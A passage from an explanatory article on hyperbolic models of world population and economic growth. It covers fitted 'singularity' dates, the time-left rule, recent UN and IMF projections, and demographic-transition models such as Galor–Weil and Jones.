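Christiano conceded that the argument depends on the estimate for the year 1, and it fails if Biraben's figure of 250 million is used instead. With that figure, Roodman's series gives growth of 0.041% a year before the year 1 and 0.037% a year from then until 1500, so growth no longer accelerates within the farming era.

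Christiano also argued that three exponentials need more constants than a hyperbola and fit the period since 1500 badly, because growth rose over several centuries. Garfinkel replied that there was no reason to expect a worldwide transition to look like a neat sum of exponentials, especially when potatoes and maize from the Americas were raising the Old World's population at the same time.

### The historical case for a jump

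Garfinkel bases his preference for a jump more on economic history than on his regressions. The industrial revolution began in Britain, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people, made little technological progress at the time. Modern countries also grow at very different rates for reasons unrelated to size. South Korea's growth rate may have been about ten times North Korea's for much of their history, which shows that institutions can hold growth back. If similar barriers once affected every country, removing them could have raised world growth abruptly.

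Energy may have been another barrier. Before industry, people got most of their energy from food, animal feed and firewood, all of which needed land, a limit that coal removed.

A hyperbola with random shocks can accommodate some of this. Christiano regarded Britain's lead of a few centuries over China as ordinary noise in a ten-thousand-year process. But Roodman's version of such a model still underpredicted the 19th-century surge, and in the discussion he called episodic acceleration "quite plausible", though he knew of no simple equation that would generate the episodes. Garfinkel thought the jump was at least comparable in plausibility to a noisy hyperbola, but not much more likely.

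### Growth rates from old hearths

Archaeologists can estimate population growth independently of McEvedy and Jones's atlas by radiocarbon-dating charcoal from ancient hearths and counting how many dates fall in each century. More people light more fires, so a rising count suggests a growing population.

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016) used such records to measure population growth during the Holocene, the warm period that began about 12,000 years ago. HeritageDaily (2015) reported that foragers in what are now Wyoming and Colorado grew in number by an average of 0.041% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. At that rate, a population doubles about every 1,700 years. Archaeology Magazine's *Analysis Suggests Farming Not Responsible for Population Boom* (2015) reported that European farming societies grew at the same rate over the same period. Zahid and colleagues found a long-term worldwide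 rate of 0.04% a year during most of the Holocene.

These averages show no acceleration, and they conflict with a hyperbola in which B = 1. Kremer's regression slope implies growth of about 0.003% a year for a world of 5 million people, less than a tenth of the measured rate.

The matching growth rates of foragers and farmers are also hard to reconcile with Hanson's fit, in which farming sped up growth 240-fold. Foragers can't always have grown at 0.04% a year, because over 200,000 years that would multiply a population by more than 10^34. Growth must have accelerated before the Holocene or near its start, and in Wyoming and Colorado it did so without farming.

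An average over thousands of years can hide surges and declines in population. Later work in central Texas indicates three long surges among hunter-gatherers over the last 12,500 years, each followed by a decline to a rough balance with resources. Garfinkel saw something similar in published graphs for other regions, where population often rose sharply around the time intensive farming began and then levelled off or fell. He compared the graphs by eye, without statistical analysis. Surges at different times in many regions could add up to fairly steady growth for the world.

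The method's raw counts exaggerate growth because older charcoal has had longer to decay or wash away, so researchers have to correct for the loss. People may also leave more datable material per head when they change how they cook or build. Christiano doubted that the dates can track growth through such changes, and Garfinkel put the chance at about one in three that the dates are almost useless for this dispute.

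### Yakovenko's four stages

Yakovenko combines the two descriptions. He keeps the hyperbolic mechanism but breaks the record in 1693. His equation for population adds a constant to the growth rate:

growth rate of N = 1/T + N/C

When population is small, the constant term 1/T dominates and growth is nearly exponential. As N rises, the second term comes to dominate and growth becomes hyperbolic with B = 1. The quantity 1/N + T/C shrinks exponentially at the rate 1/T. When it reaches T/C, 1/N is zero and population is infinite.

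Yakovenko derives this from two linked equations, in which knowledge and technology speed up population growth and population speeds up the growth of knowledge. The equations have the same form as Korotayev and Malkov's core model. A nonzero constant, which keeps growth in that model from being exactly hyperbolic, produces the early exponential stage in Yakovenko's.

| Years fitted | T (years) | C (billion person-years) | Singularity date | Growth rate in 1693 |
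|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1700 | 2,800 | 1,090 | 3130 | 0.09% |
| 1700 to 2000 | 593 | 263 | 2030 | 0.39% |

(The paper's abstract prints 2,080 for the first T, but its other figures require 2,800.)

From 10,000 to 3000 BCE the first curve is almost exponential, growing at about 0.036% a year, and then it gradually steepens. If it had continued, the world would now have about 800 million people. Instead, population switched to the second curve, and the growth rate more than quadrupled where the two curves cross.

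The early rate is close to the radiocarbon estimate of 0.04%, which supports it because the two sources are largely independent. The smoothness of the early curve is weaker evidence because it may come from HYDE's interpolation. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* divides the same millennia at two points where Yakovenko has no break: growth becomes 4.5 times faster after about 5500 BCE, and population later stalls near 200 million for more than 500 years.

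The date of 1693 is uncertain as well. In Kremer's series, population was already growing by about 0.25% a year in the 16th century, three times the rate on Yakovenko's first curve. The break may therefore have been earlier or more gradual than two crossing curves suggest.

Yakovenko attributes it to fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose almost linearly with population, by 17.7 parts per million for each extra billion people. But Graber warned about this kind of match between two rising series. The timing is also a problem, because Garfinkel notes that coal mattered little to world growth before the 19th century.

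### A peak of 8.23 billion in 2030?

After 2000, population fell behind the second curve. To describe the bend, Yakovenko borrowed a formula from quantum physics that keeps 1/N from reaching zero:

1/N = √((t_s − t)² + τ²) / C

Here t_s is the singularity date, 2030, and τ is 32 years. Long before 2030, τ hardly matters and the curve is nearly a hyperbola. In 2030 the first term under the root is zero, and population peaks at C/τ, or about 8.23 billion. The decline mirrors the rise because the formula squares the time between a given year and 2030. Population falls to 5.8 billion in 2062, the level the curve gives for 1998.

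World population has already passed that peak. It was about 8.3 billion in the autumn of 2026, while the curve gives 8.17 billion for that year. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly below the United Nations ones, but the difference is too small to explain the gap. His figure for 2023 was 8.062 billion, and three more years of growth at about 0.9% a year bring it to 8.28 billion. The curve also shows growth slowing to about 0.4% a year by 2026, less than half the recent rate.

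The predicted height of the peak was therefore wrong, and a peak in 2030 would require growth to stop within four years. The United Nations' medium projection puts the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko allowed for a delay of "a decade or two", which he thought would not affect his main findings. Such a delay would not affect the hyperbolic fit from 1700 to 2000, but it would contradict the formula for the bend, which sets the peak at the singularity date.

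The historical data did not require a peak at that date. Yakovenko expects a bend because growth can't keep accelerating once its timescale is as short as a human life, but this does not explain why population should then fall. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier proposed a curve that levels off instead. Yakovenko rejected it because it would put the largest yearly increase in population in 2030, and the yearly increase has already peaked. That is a good argument against Kapitza's curve with a date of 2030, but it doesn't rule out a plateau.

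He also forecasts that annual carbon dioxide emissions will peak in 2030, but he set that date before fitting the carbon dioxide curve, so the forecast adds no evidence for it.

### A staircase along a hyperbola

The same data can support both descriptions because Hanson's jumps are so regular. During the hunting era output grew about 480-fold, and growth then became 240 times as fast. During the farming era output grew about 190-fold, and growth then became 150 times as fast. If growth is proportional to Y^B, these steps imply

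B = ln 240 / ln 480 ≈ 0.89 and B = ln 150 / ln 190 ≈ 0.95

A smooth hyperbola with B near 0.9 would therefore pass close to each step of the staircase. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses De Long's output series without the allowance for new goods and concludes that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy. Hanson used the series with that allowance and saw three growth modes.

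The two accounts differ over what happened between the jumps, and the estimates for those periods are too poor to decide between them. World totals can also make a real break in one sector or country look like gradual acceleration. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, the economic historian Anton Howes pointed out that a huge improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have moved total output, because most of the economy was agricultural.

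If growth depends on the economy's size through one stable law, a forecaster can calculate a singularity date from today's output. If growth instead jumps from one regime to another, each jump needs its own cause, and a curve fitted across past jumps can't date the next one unless that cause also depends on size. Hanson suggested that it might, because a new growth mode may be impossible below some minimum scale, or because people in a larger economy make more attempts to find one. Growth would then roughly follow a hyperbola, with large random steps.

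Even if past growth rose in separate jumps, it could speed up again. Garfinkel thought that two past jumps, taken alone, would suggest a better than even chance of at least one more, though lower odds than a hyperbola gives. Roodman added that if Hanson's ratios held, the growth mode after the next one could follow within days and double output in seconds, which amounts to a singularity. But if the industrial jump came from something that can happen only once, such as the switch from firewood and muscle to fossil fuels, forecasters can learn little from its size about whether another will come.

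## Why do the fitted dates fall in the 21st century?

Most hyperbolas fitted to population or output become infinite between about 2005 and 2080. The main reason is that the current growth rate and the scale effect determine how much time is left before a hyperbola becomes infinite, and at modern growth rates that time is between two decades and two centuries.

### The time-left rule

The growth rate on a hyperbola is r = s·y^B, so y^(−B) equals s/r. Substituting this into the earlier formula for the time left, y^(−B)/(sB), gives

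t_c − t = 1/(B·r)

The constant s and the size y cancel, so the time left depends only on the scale effect and the growth rate. Von Foerster and colleagues had an equivalent rule, in which the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left. Yakovenko states the rule for B = 1, where 1/r, the "growth time", equals the time left. For example, the growth time is 300 years when the singularity is 300 years away.

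| Growth rate per year | Years left if B = 1 | Years left if B = 0.75 | Years left if B = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 133 | 200 |
| 2% | 50 | 67 | 100 |
| 3% | 33 | 44 | 67 |
| 5% | 20 | 27 | 40 |

Since 1950 world population has grown by 1% to 2% a year, and most population fits have a B close to 1. Output has grown by 3% to 5% a year, and most output fits have a B close to 0.5. Output's faster growth and lower B roughly cancel, since 2% growth with B = 1 and 4% growth with B = 0.5 both put the singularity 50 years away. A hyperbola fitted to either series in the late 20th century was therefore likely to give a date in the 21st.

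The rule also gives another way to plot the data. On a hyperbola, 1/r falls in a straight line that reaches zero at t_c, and the steepness of the line is B, so one graph gives both t_c and B. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* uses this plot on a population series of 206 points. The line from about 1680 to 1966 reaches zero in 2026 when extended, but after 1966 the plot turns upward. Growth rates are much noisier than population totals. The researchers had to merge conflicting estimates and smooth them before calculating growth rates, and some of the straightness may come from the smoothing.

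### Applying the rule to published fits

Unless a source is named for it, each date worked out from here on is a new calculation and not a published estimate.

In 1960 the doomsday curve was growing at 1.48% a year with a B of 1.01. The rule gives 1/(1.01 × 0.0148), or 67 years, which puts the singularity in 2027. Actual growth averaged about 1.9% a year in both the 1950s and the 1960s. At that rate the rule gives 52 years, which would have put the date in 2012. The older estimates in the fit lowered the curve's growth rate and so made the date later.

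For Roodman's output fits the discrepancy runs the other way. In the fit to the full series, s is 0.000149 and B is 0.518. Output in 2019 was $73,640 billion, so the curve's growth rate that year was

0.000149 × 73,640^0.518 ≈ 4.9%

Actual output grew by 2.9% in 2019. The table repeats the calculation for all four of his samples.

| Sample | B | Growth in 2019 on the curve | Date from the rule | Roodman's median date | Date from actual growth of 2.9% |
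|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1,000,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.518 | 4.9% | 2058 | 2060 | 2086 |
| From 1,000,000 BCE, one per decade | 0.630 | 8.5% | 2038 | 2041 | 2074 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.429 | 4.4% | 2072 | 2073 | 2099 |
| From 10,000 BCE, one per decade (preferred) | 0.552 | 7.1% | 2044 | 2047 | 2081 |

The rule comes within three years of each median date. They differ because random shocks in Roodman's model slightly slow the approach to infinity.

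The last column shows how much the dates depend on growth that has not happened. The preferred fit reaches infinity in 2047 because its curve was growing at 7.1% a year in 2019, more than twice the actual rate. With the same B and the actual growth rate of about 3%, the date is around 2080. A single year may be unrepresentative, but growth averaged only 3.5% between 2010 and 2019, and a curve with the same B through the figures for those two years reaches infinity in 2066. The modelled shocks to annual growth are about 10 percentage points in 2019, so a shortfall of 4 points is not unusual under the model.

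Roodman's population fit has no such gap. Its curve grows at 1.2% in 2019, close to the actual 1.1%, and with a B of 0.558 the rule gives 2166, near his own median of 2175. The two scale effects are almost identical, so the 128 years between his population and output dates come from the difference in growth rates. Most of those years arise because actual output was growing much faster than population, at 2.9% a year against 1.1%. The output curve grows faster still, which accounts for only about 34 of the years, the difference between 2047 and 2081.

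### Why the date recedes

With B fixed at 1, two population figures are enough to determine a singularity date. If population is N₁ in year t₁ and N₂ in year t₂, the straight-line fall of 1/N gives

t_c = t₂ + (t₂ − t₁)·N₁/(N₂ − N₁)

The calculation is simple when population rises by exactly one billion. After a rise from 2 billion to 3 billion, the time left until the singularity is twice as long as the rise took, and after a rise from 5 billion to 6 billion, it is five times as long. Johansen and Sornette list the years in which the world reached each billion. It reached 2 billion in 1927 and 3 billion in 1960, 33 years later, which puts the singularity 66 years after 1960, in 2026. These two dates reproduce the doomsday year without any curve fitting. The world reached 5 billion in 1987 and 6 billion in 1999, which gives 2059. According to the United Nations, it reached 7 billion in 2011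 and 8 billion in 2022, which gives 2099.

The date is sensitive to the population estimates used. With the often-quoted figures of 1.65 billion for 1900 and 3.02 billion for 1960, the curve reaches infinity in 2032. Roodman's table has 1.56 billion for 1900, and using his figures for both years moves the date to 2023. Figures for later years are more accurate but give a much later date. A hyperbola through the United Nations totals for 2000 and 2020 reaches infinity in about 2092.

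The next table does the same for each decade since 1950, with Roodman's figures for population and output. For output, the formula uses Y^0.552 in place of N.

| Period | Population growth per year | Population date (B = 1) | Output growth per year | Output date (B = 0.552) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 1.9% | 2009 | 4.6% | 1995 |
| 1960–1970 | 1.9% | 2017 | 4.9% | 2002 |
| 1970–1980 | 1.8% | 2029 | 3.8% | 2023 |
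| 1980–1990 | 1.7% | 2044 | 3.0% | 2045 |
| 1990–2000 | 1.4% | 2065 | 3.0% | 2055 |
| 2000–2010 | 1.2% | 2086 | 3.8% | 2053 |
| 2010–2019 | 1.1% | 2102 | 3.5% | 2066 |

The predicted date stays fixed only if the growth rate keeps rising, so that the time left shrinks by one year every year. If the growth rate is constant, the singularity stays equally far ahead, and its date moves one year later every year. Output grew at 3.0% in both the 1980s and the 1990s, and the output date moved ten years later in ten years. If growth slows, the date moves later by more than a year every year. The population date moved 85 years later, from 2017 to 2102, while the end of the data moved 49 years later.

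The date predicted by a fit to the whole record moves more slowly, because the older observations don't change. Roodman's preferred series gives a median date of 2031 with data to 2000, and 2047 with data to 2019. Nineteen more years of data brought the singularity only three years closer, from 31 years ahead to 28. With De Long's output estimates, also ending in 2000, the date was 2022, which has already passed. Johansen and Sornette's population date moved later by almost as many years as they added to their data.

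Before 1950 the two-point dates are erratic. Population growth from 1600 to 1700 gives 2883, from 1700 to 1820 gives 1985, and from 1820 to 1870 gives 2093. This casts doubt on the 1960 paper's claim that Charlemagne, Elizabeth I and Napoleon could have predicted doomsday to within 300, 110 and 30 years. With Roodman's figures, a hyperbola through the population in the years 1 and 800 ends in 3381. Replacing 800 with 1600 gives 2292, and with 1820 gives 2170. These dates are about 1,350, 265 and 143 years after 2027. A fit to many points would behave somewhat differently, and the 1960 paper used other estimates, including a much smaller population for the time of Christ, but the stability it described depends on the data used.

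Bellina and colleagues cite the same passage as evidence that the date depends on the last observation. Their conclusion is sound, but they misread the passage. They say Charlemagne would have placed the singularity 300 years into his own future, while the paper they cite gives 300 years as the size of his error. They consider it "almost impossible" to estimate a reliable date, and note that their own dates differ from earlier ones because their data are more recent.

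### Trading the exponent against the date

Letting B vary also makes the singularity date harder to estimate. In the solution y = K/(t_c − t)^k, where k is 1/B, a later singularity date t_c makes the curve flatter, while a larger k makes it steeper. These effects can largely offset each other, so an early singularity with a small k can fit the data about as well as a late one with a large k.

In the eight versions of Johansen and Sornette's population series, the date and the exponent rise together, from 2034 with k = 1.20, through 2043 with k = 1.24 and 2056 with k = 1.39, to 2062 with k = 1.46. Their formula also gave a second solution for the main series, with k = 1.7 and a date of 2079. For the Dow Jones average, they found solutions dated 2007 and 2009 whose typical errors were only about 16% larger than that of the preferred fit, dated 2053.

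Population totals do little to determine the singularity date. The table gives three curves that all pass through Roodman's population figures for 1700 and 2000 but become infinite in different decades. Populations are in billions.

| Singularity date | k | 1820 | 1900 | 1950 | 2000 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.48 | 2.36 | 6.08 | 17.5 |
| 2040 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 1.57 | 2.53 | 6.08 | 12.8 |
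| 2050 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.65 | 2.67 | 6.08 | 11.1 |
| Estimated population | – | 1.04 | 1.56 | 2.53 | 6.08 | 7.9 |

Up to 2000, all three curves are within about 11% of the estimates in the table. The middle curve is closest, but estimates for 1900 range from 1.56 to 1.65 billion, a range that includes two of the three curves' values. The curves separate widely only after 2000, when all three are far too high. Comparing growth rates would have revealed the problem sooner, because in 2000 the curves were growing at between 2.4% and 3.2% a year while the world's population was growing at 1.3%.

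The exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 that Yakovenko attributes to Johansen and Sornette's population fits appear to come from the wrong series. Johansen and Sornette's table lists them for a world stock market index, with dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060 (the last misprinted as 2050), and gives no exponents for population. The trade-off between exponent and date is real, but these numbers don't support Yakovenko's inference that Johansen and Sornette's population data are consistent with an exponent of 1.

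*End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the 1960 curve with sliders, suggests that a date of 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well. By the time-left rule, that curve grows at only 0.8% a year in 1960, less than half the actual rate in that decade. A curve can look acceptable on a graph of total population even when its growth rate is badly wrong.

*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* compares the difficulty to one in physics. Some properties of a liquid tend towards infinity as it approaches a critical point. If researchers take all their measurements far from that point, they also get large errors in the fitted constants, even when the curve fits the measurements closely.

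The date can also depend on how a model handles the slowdown. Yakovenko's formula for the recent bend in population always lies below the hyperbola it is based on, so the hyperbola has to run slightly above the actual population to match the data after 2000. This moves its singularity to the fairly early date of 2030. He reports that dates of 2040 and 2050 fit the data well enough up to 2000, but that his formula can't match the later data with either of them. In 1996 Kapitza, who rounded off the hyperbola in a different way, put the corresponding date at 2007, and he later moved it to 2000. The difference in formula explains part of the 23 to 30 years between the two physicists' dates.

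### The dates compared

In a note at the end of their paper, Johansen and Sornette also cite a study by Laurent Nottale, Jean Chaline and Pierre Grou of 14 periods of economic crisis in Western history, from the Neolithic to 1975. The gaps between crises shrink by a roughly constant factor of 1.32, and the sequence converges on 2080, give or take 30 years. As with the milestones of cosmic history, the result depends on which events a historian considers important.

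The table collects the main dates. It leaves out Yakovenko's year 3130, which comes from a curve that population had already left by 1700.

| Series | Fit | Data end | B | Singularity date | Years after the data end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Von Foerster and colleagues | 1958 | 1.01 | 2027 | 69 |
| Population | *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* | 1966 | 1 | 2026 | 60 |
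| Population | Korotayev and Malkov | 1973 | 1 | 2014 | 41 |
| Population | Kapitza | – | 1 | 2007, later 2000 | – |
| Population | Johansen and Sornette, with oscillations | 1998 | 0.72 | 2056 | 58 |
| Population | Johansen and Sornette, plain power law | 1999 | 0.53 | 2078 | 79 |
| Population | Yakovenko | 2000 | 1 | 2030 | 30 |
| Population | Roodman | 2019 | 0.56 | 2175 | 156 |
| Output | Korotayev and Malkov | 1973 | 0.5 | 2006 | 33 |
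| Output | Hanson's hyperbola | about 2000 | – | 2004 | about 4 |
| Output | Roodman, De Long's series | 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 | 22 |
| Output | Roodman, own series cut short | 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 | 31 |
| Output | Roodman, preferred | 2019 | 0.55 | 2047 | 28 |
| Output | Roodman, three other samples | 2019 | 0.43–0.63 | 2041–2073 | 22–54 |
| Output (faulty totals) | Bellina and colleagues | 2018 | 0.5 | 2048 | 30 |
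| World income per person | Roodman | 2019 | 1.70 | 2028 | 9 |
| Income per person in France | Roodman | 2019 | 0.95 | 2065 | 46 |
| Dow Jones average | Johansen and Sornette | 1999 | – | 2053 | 54 |
| Economic crises | Nottale, Chaline and Grou | 1975 | – | 2080 | 105 |
| Milestones | Korotayev | – | – | 2027 and 2029 | – |
| Milestones, refitted | Bellina and colleagues | – | – | 2016 and 2058 | – |

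Most of the dates fall 20 to 80 years after the end of the data they were fitted to, as expected from the time-left rule at modern growth rates, so their clustering in the 21st century looks less like a consensus.

### Why their agreement is weak evidence

Johansen and Sornette found it remarkable that fits to population, output and share prices all gave roughly the same date. The agreement would be more impressive if the fits didn't share so much of their data. Their figures for ancient times come from a few reconstructions that draw on one another, and those since 1950 come from much the same population totals and national accounts.

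The recent figures also affect the date far more than the ancient ones do. Roodman multiplied his ancient output figures by as much as 2.7, and the date moved by four years. Removing the observations after 2000 moved it by sixteen. Two analysts could therefore use very different figures for the Roman Empire and still get similar dates, because both have to fit the 20th-century figures. Their agreement would be little evidence that growth was hyperbolic before then. The time-left rule gives a date for any growing series, even one that is not hyperbolic. If an analyst assumed B = 1, a population that had always grown at 2% a year would appear to be 50 years from a singularity.

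The choice of end date for the data makes some of the agreement almost automatic. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, published in 2025, gives 2026, almost exactly the 1960 result. But that date comes from data up to 1966, only eight years after the 1960 paper's last estimate. Korotayev and Malkov stopped at 1973, and Yakovenko fitted his hyperbola to the years before 2000. Ending a fit where growth changed is reasonable for describing the earlier period, but it removes the observations that would have moved the date. Roodman's population fit includes them and gives 2175.

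A selection effect probably contributes too, because people are most likely to fit explosive curves when growth is unusually fast. Deevey's long-run population graph and the doomsday paper appeared within two months of each other in the autumn of 1960, near the peak of world population growth. During the 14th century, when population fell slightly, the same method would have given no future date. In 1700 it could have given a date more than a thousand years away, too distant to cause much alarm.

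Deevey's graph is also biased towards the present. It plots population against years before the present, both on logarithmic scales, and any rising straight line on such axes becomes infinite at the present day, whichever year that is. Roodman points out that the graph's nearly straight line implies an infinite population at around the time Deevey was writing.

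## Why did population and output leave the curve?

Growth stopped accelerating in the leading economies long before it did in the world overall. American income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration for well over a century. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year and has since fallen by more than half. World output growth peaked in the same decade, at 4.9% a year in Roodman's series, partly because countries such as Japan were catching up with the leaders.

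Output growth is now far below what the curve predicts. Output grew fourteenfold between 1950 and 2019. With a scale effect B of 0.55, that increase should have multiplied the growth rate by 4.3. Growth averaged 4.6% a year in the 1950s, so it should have reached about 20%, but it averaged 3.5% in the 2010s.

Output growth is roughly the sum of population growth and growth in income per person. Between the 1960s and the 2010s, output growth fell by 1.4 percentage points, and slower population growth accounts for 0.8 of them.

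### Current growth and projections

The latest United Nations revision, dated July 2024, projects a population of 8.30 billion in July 2026 and growth of 0.83% for the year, falling to 0.5% by 2046 (Statistics Times, *World population*, 2026). The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and decline slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100, which is 700 million lower than it projected a decade earlier. A quarter of the world's people already live in countries whose population has peaked.

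The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect an earlier peak, in 2056, at about 9 billion, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report on their August 2026 paper. They estimate that women now have about 2.2 children each, or fewer, which may be below the replacement level for the first time in history. Replacement is about 2.1 in countries with low mortality and slightly higher for the world. Population can keep growing for decades after fertility reaches that level, because the large generations born earlier are still having children. The two economists found fertility trending downward in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of a lasting recovery in any.

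World output is growing faster than population, but its growth rate isn't rising either. The International Monetary Fund's October 2026 outlook forecasts growth of 3.1% for 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025 (Al-Monitor, *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook*, 2026). War has raised energy prices, so 2026 may be unusually weak, but the Fund expects only 3.4% in 2027, and 1.8% in the advanced economies (后, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, 2026).

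The time-left rule puts the population singularity 120 years away at 0.83% growth with B = 1, and the output singularity 59 years away at 3.1% growth with B = 0.55.

### The demographic transition

In the Malthusian regime, higher incomes led to faster population growth. The demographic transition reversed that relationship. As living standards rise, death rates fall first, so population grows faster. Birth rates fall later, and growth slows.

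*Population, Technology, and Growth* gives figures for Western Europe, which went through the change early. Output grew by 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1700 and by 0.6% a year from 1700 to 1820, and population growth absorbed about two-thirds of the increase in both periods. That share fell to 40% between 1820 and 1870, and to 20% between 1929 and 1990.

Life expectancy in France rose from 25 to 40 years between the 1740s and the 1840s. Fertility also rose for a time, because people who could afford to marry were more likely to do so. It peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875, then fell quickly. England had 154 births a year for every thousand women aged 15 to 44 in the 1870s, but 109 in the first decade of the 20th century.

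According to Galor's *Fertility and Growth* (2012), the demographic transition began to spread around the world at the end of the 19th century. Death rates in many poorer countries fell much faster than they had in Europe, because those countries could import vaccines and other medical technology. Their populations grew faster than Europe's ever had, which helped push the growth rate of world population to its peak in the 1960s.

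### A feedback loop with a missing link

Kremer's hyperbola depends on a loop in which more people produce more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. The demographic transition removed the last step. A short model shows why this matters even if people produce ideas the same way as before.

Let A be the level of technology and N the population, and suppose that

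dA/dt = g·N·√A

This is the earlier invention equation with ψ = 1 and φ = 1/2. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, g·N/√A, so ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Each time technology quadruples, it takes twice as many people to keep it growing at the same rate.

Suppose first that population grows at a fixed rate n, whatever happens to output. Technology can grow steadily only if N/√A stays constant, so √A must also grow at rate n, and A at 2n. (For other values of φ below 1, A grows at n/(1 − φ).) The economy tends towards this rate by itself. If technology grows faster than 2n, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the population, and progress slows.

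Income per person in the farming model is A·N^(−λ), where λ is the importance of land, so it grows at 2n − λn, where n is the population growth rate. If population grows by 1% a year and λ = 1/3, income per person grows by 1.67% a year indefinitely. Each generation makes more discoveries than the last, but only enough to keep the percentage growth rate the same.

Now let population respond to output, as in the Malthusian regime. Income per person stays at subsistence, so A is proportional to N^λ, and the growth rate of population is proportional to N^B with

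B = 1 − λ(1 − φ) = 1 − (1/3)(1/2) = 5/6

Growth is hyperbolic, although ideas are exactly as hard to find as before. By the time population has doubled, technology has risen by 26%, which makes a given percentage improvement 12% harder. But twice as many people are looking for ideas, so the growth rate rises by 78%.

The table compares three economies in which technology initially grows at 0.1% a year. Population responds to output in the first, grows at a fixed 0.05% a year in the second, and stays constant in the third.

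| Years elapsed | Population growth if it responds to output | Technology growth if population responds | Technology growth with fixed population growth | Technology growth with constant population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.100% |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.091% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.087% |
| 360 | 3.0% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 0.085% |

In the last row, the first economy is 40 years from a singularity, but its population already has to grow at 3% a year, close to the fastest rates that whole countries have sustained. If family size then stops rising with income, the economy leaves the hyperbola. The same theory can therefore explain both thousands of years of acceleration and its end.

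The model is harder to reconcile with Roodman's objection that American income growth stayed steady while population growth fell, because halving population growth in the model eventually halves income growth. A rising share of people working in research can offset this slowdown for a while, and slow adjustment can delay it. With population growing at 1% a year, technology's growth rate takes about 70 years to move halfway to a new long-run value.

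If world population stops growing and nothing replaces population growth as a driver of technology, the theory predicts that technology will grow gradually more slowly. With φ = 1/2, if technology is growing at 2% a year when population levels off, it would be growing at 1% a year a century later.

### Galor and Weil: more schooling, fewer children

The short model takes the change in family size as given. Kremer explained the change by assuming that, once people are rich, population growth falls as income rises. Galor and Weil wanted to derive it from parents' choices, and in *Population, Technology, and Growth* they traced it to the speed of technological change rather than to income.

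Each parent in their model divides time between work and children. Schooling a child takes extra time, so

number of children = time spent on children / (basic time per child + schooling time per child)

Very poor parents must spend most of their time earning enough to survive. A rise in wages frees some of that time, and they raise more children. Above a certain income, parents spend a constant share of their time on children, and higher wages alone no longer change how many they have.

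For example, suppose parents above that income spend 30% of their time on children, and an unschooled child takes 15%. A poor parent who has to work 85% of the time can raise one child. Each child has only one parent in the model, so the population stays constant. As wages rise, the parent can raise two children, and the population doubles every generation. If schooling then adds another 15% per child, the parent has only one again, despite being much richer.

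Parents pay for schooling only when technology changes quickly enough. Galor and Weil took this idea from the economist Theodore Schultz, who argued that children can learn farming by watching their parents if the methods stay the same. When methods keep changing, the parents' knowledge loses value, and children gain more from learning how to judge new methods.

The model begins with a small population, slow technological progress and no schooling. Over thousands of years the population grows and progress speeds up slightly, while income stays near subsistence. Eventually progress is fast enough to make schooling worthwhile. Educated people then speed up progress further, which makes schooling more valuable. Population growth rises at first, because parents can afford more children, and falls once schooling their children takes up enough of their time.

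English records broadly fit this sequence. People born between 1801 and 1805 averaged 2.3 years of schooling, those born between 1852 and 1856 averaged 5.2, and those born between 1897 and 1906 averaged 9.1. Fertility kept rising during the first increase in schooling and fell during the second. The model allows for both because wages and schooling affect family size in opposite directions, which also makes the model harder to test.

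The role of population in the take-off is an assumption. Galor and Weil acknowledge that if the value of schooling depended on the level of technology rather than how fast it changes, a similar take-off would occur even with a constant population. We can't tell from the historical sequence which version is right. Galor and Weil also say that the model doesn't fully apply to countries developing today, which can import technology even if their own populations are small.

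Their equation for technology fits poorly after the transition. It implies that technology always grows faster when population is larger, so income growth should keep rising as long as population does. But world population roughly quadrupled during the 20th century, while income growth in the leading economies stayed about the same. An equation in which ideas get harder to find avoids this problem.

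### Jones's simulated history

In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001), Charles Jones built that feature into a model with its own demographic transition. He aimed to reproduce thousands of years of nearly constant living standards followed by a dramatic rise within two centuries. His simulation starts in 25,000 BCE, and Roodman considers his work the most ambitious attempt to match this kind of theory to the historical record.

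People in the model choose between consumption and children, and death rates fall as consumption rises. Near subsistence, higher wages let people afford larger families. As wages rise further, parents give up more income to look after children, and birth rates fall. Rising income therefore causes the transition without Galor and Weil's link to the speed of technological change.

Before the transition, the feedback loop between people and ideas makes growth accelerate if the benefit of having more inventors outweighs both the shortage of land and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the short model, this condition is B > 0. After the transition, income growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows.

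To match history, Jones's simulation needed a large increase in the share of output that goes to inventors, in addition to the loop. This increase represents better property rights and other institutions that reward innovation. Jones concluded that it was arguably the single most important factor in the move to modern growth.

That result weakens the case for a hyperbola driven by population size alone, because if the industrial revolution needed better rewards for invention, population size did not determine its date. The rising share was an input to Jones's simulation, so the model shows what better rewards could have done but doesn't explain why they came when they did.

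### Kapitza's levelling curve

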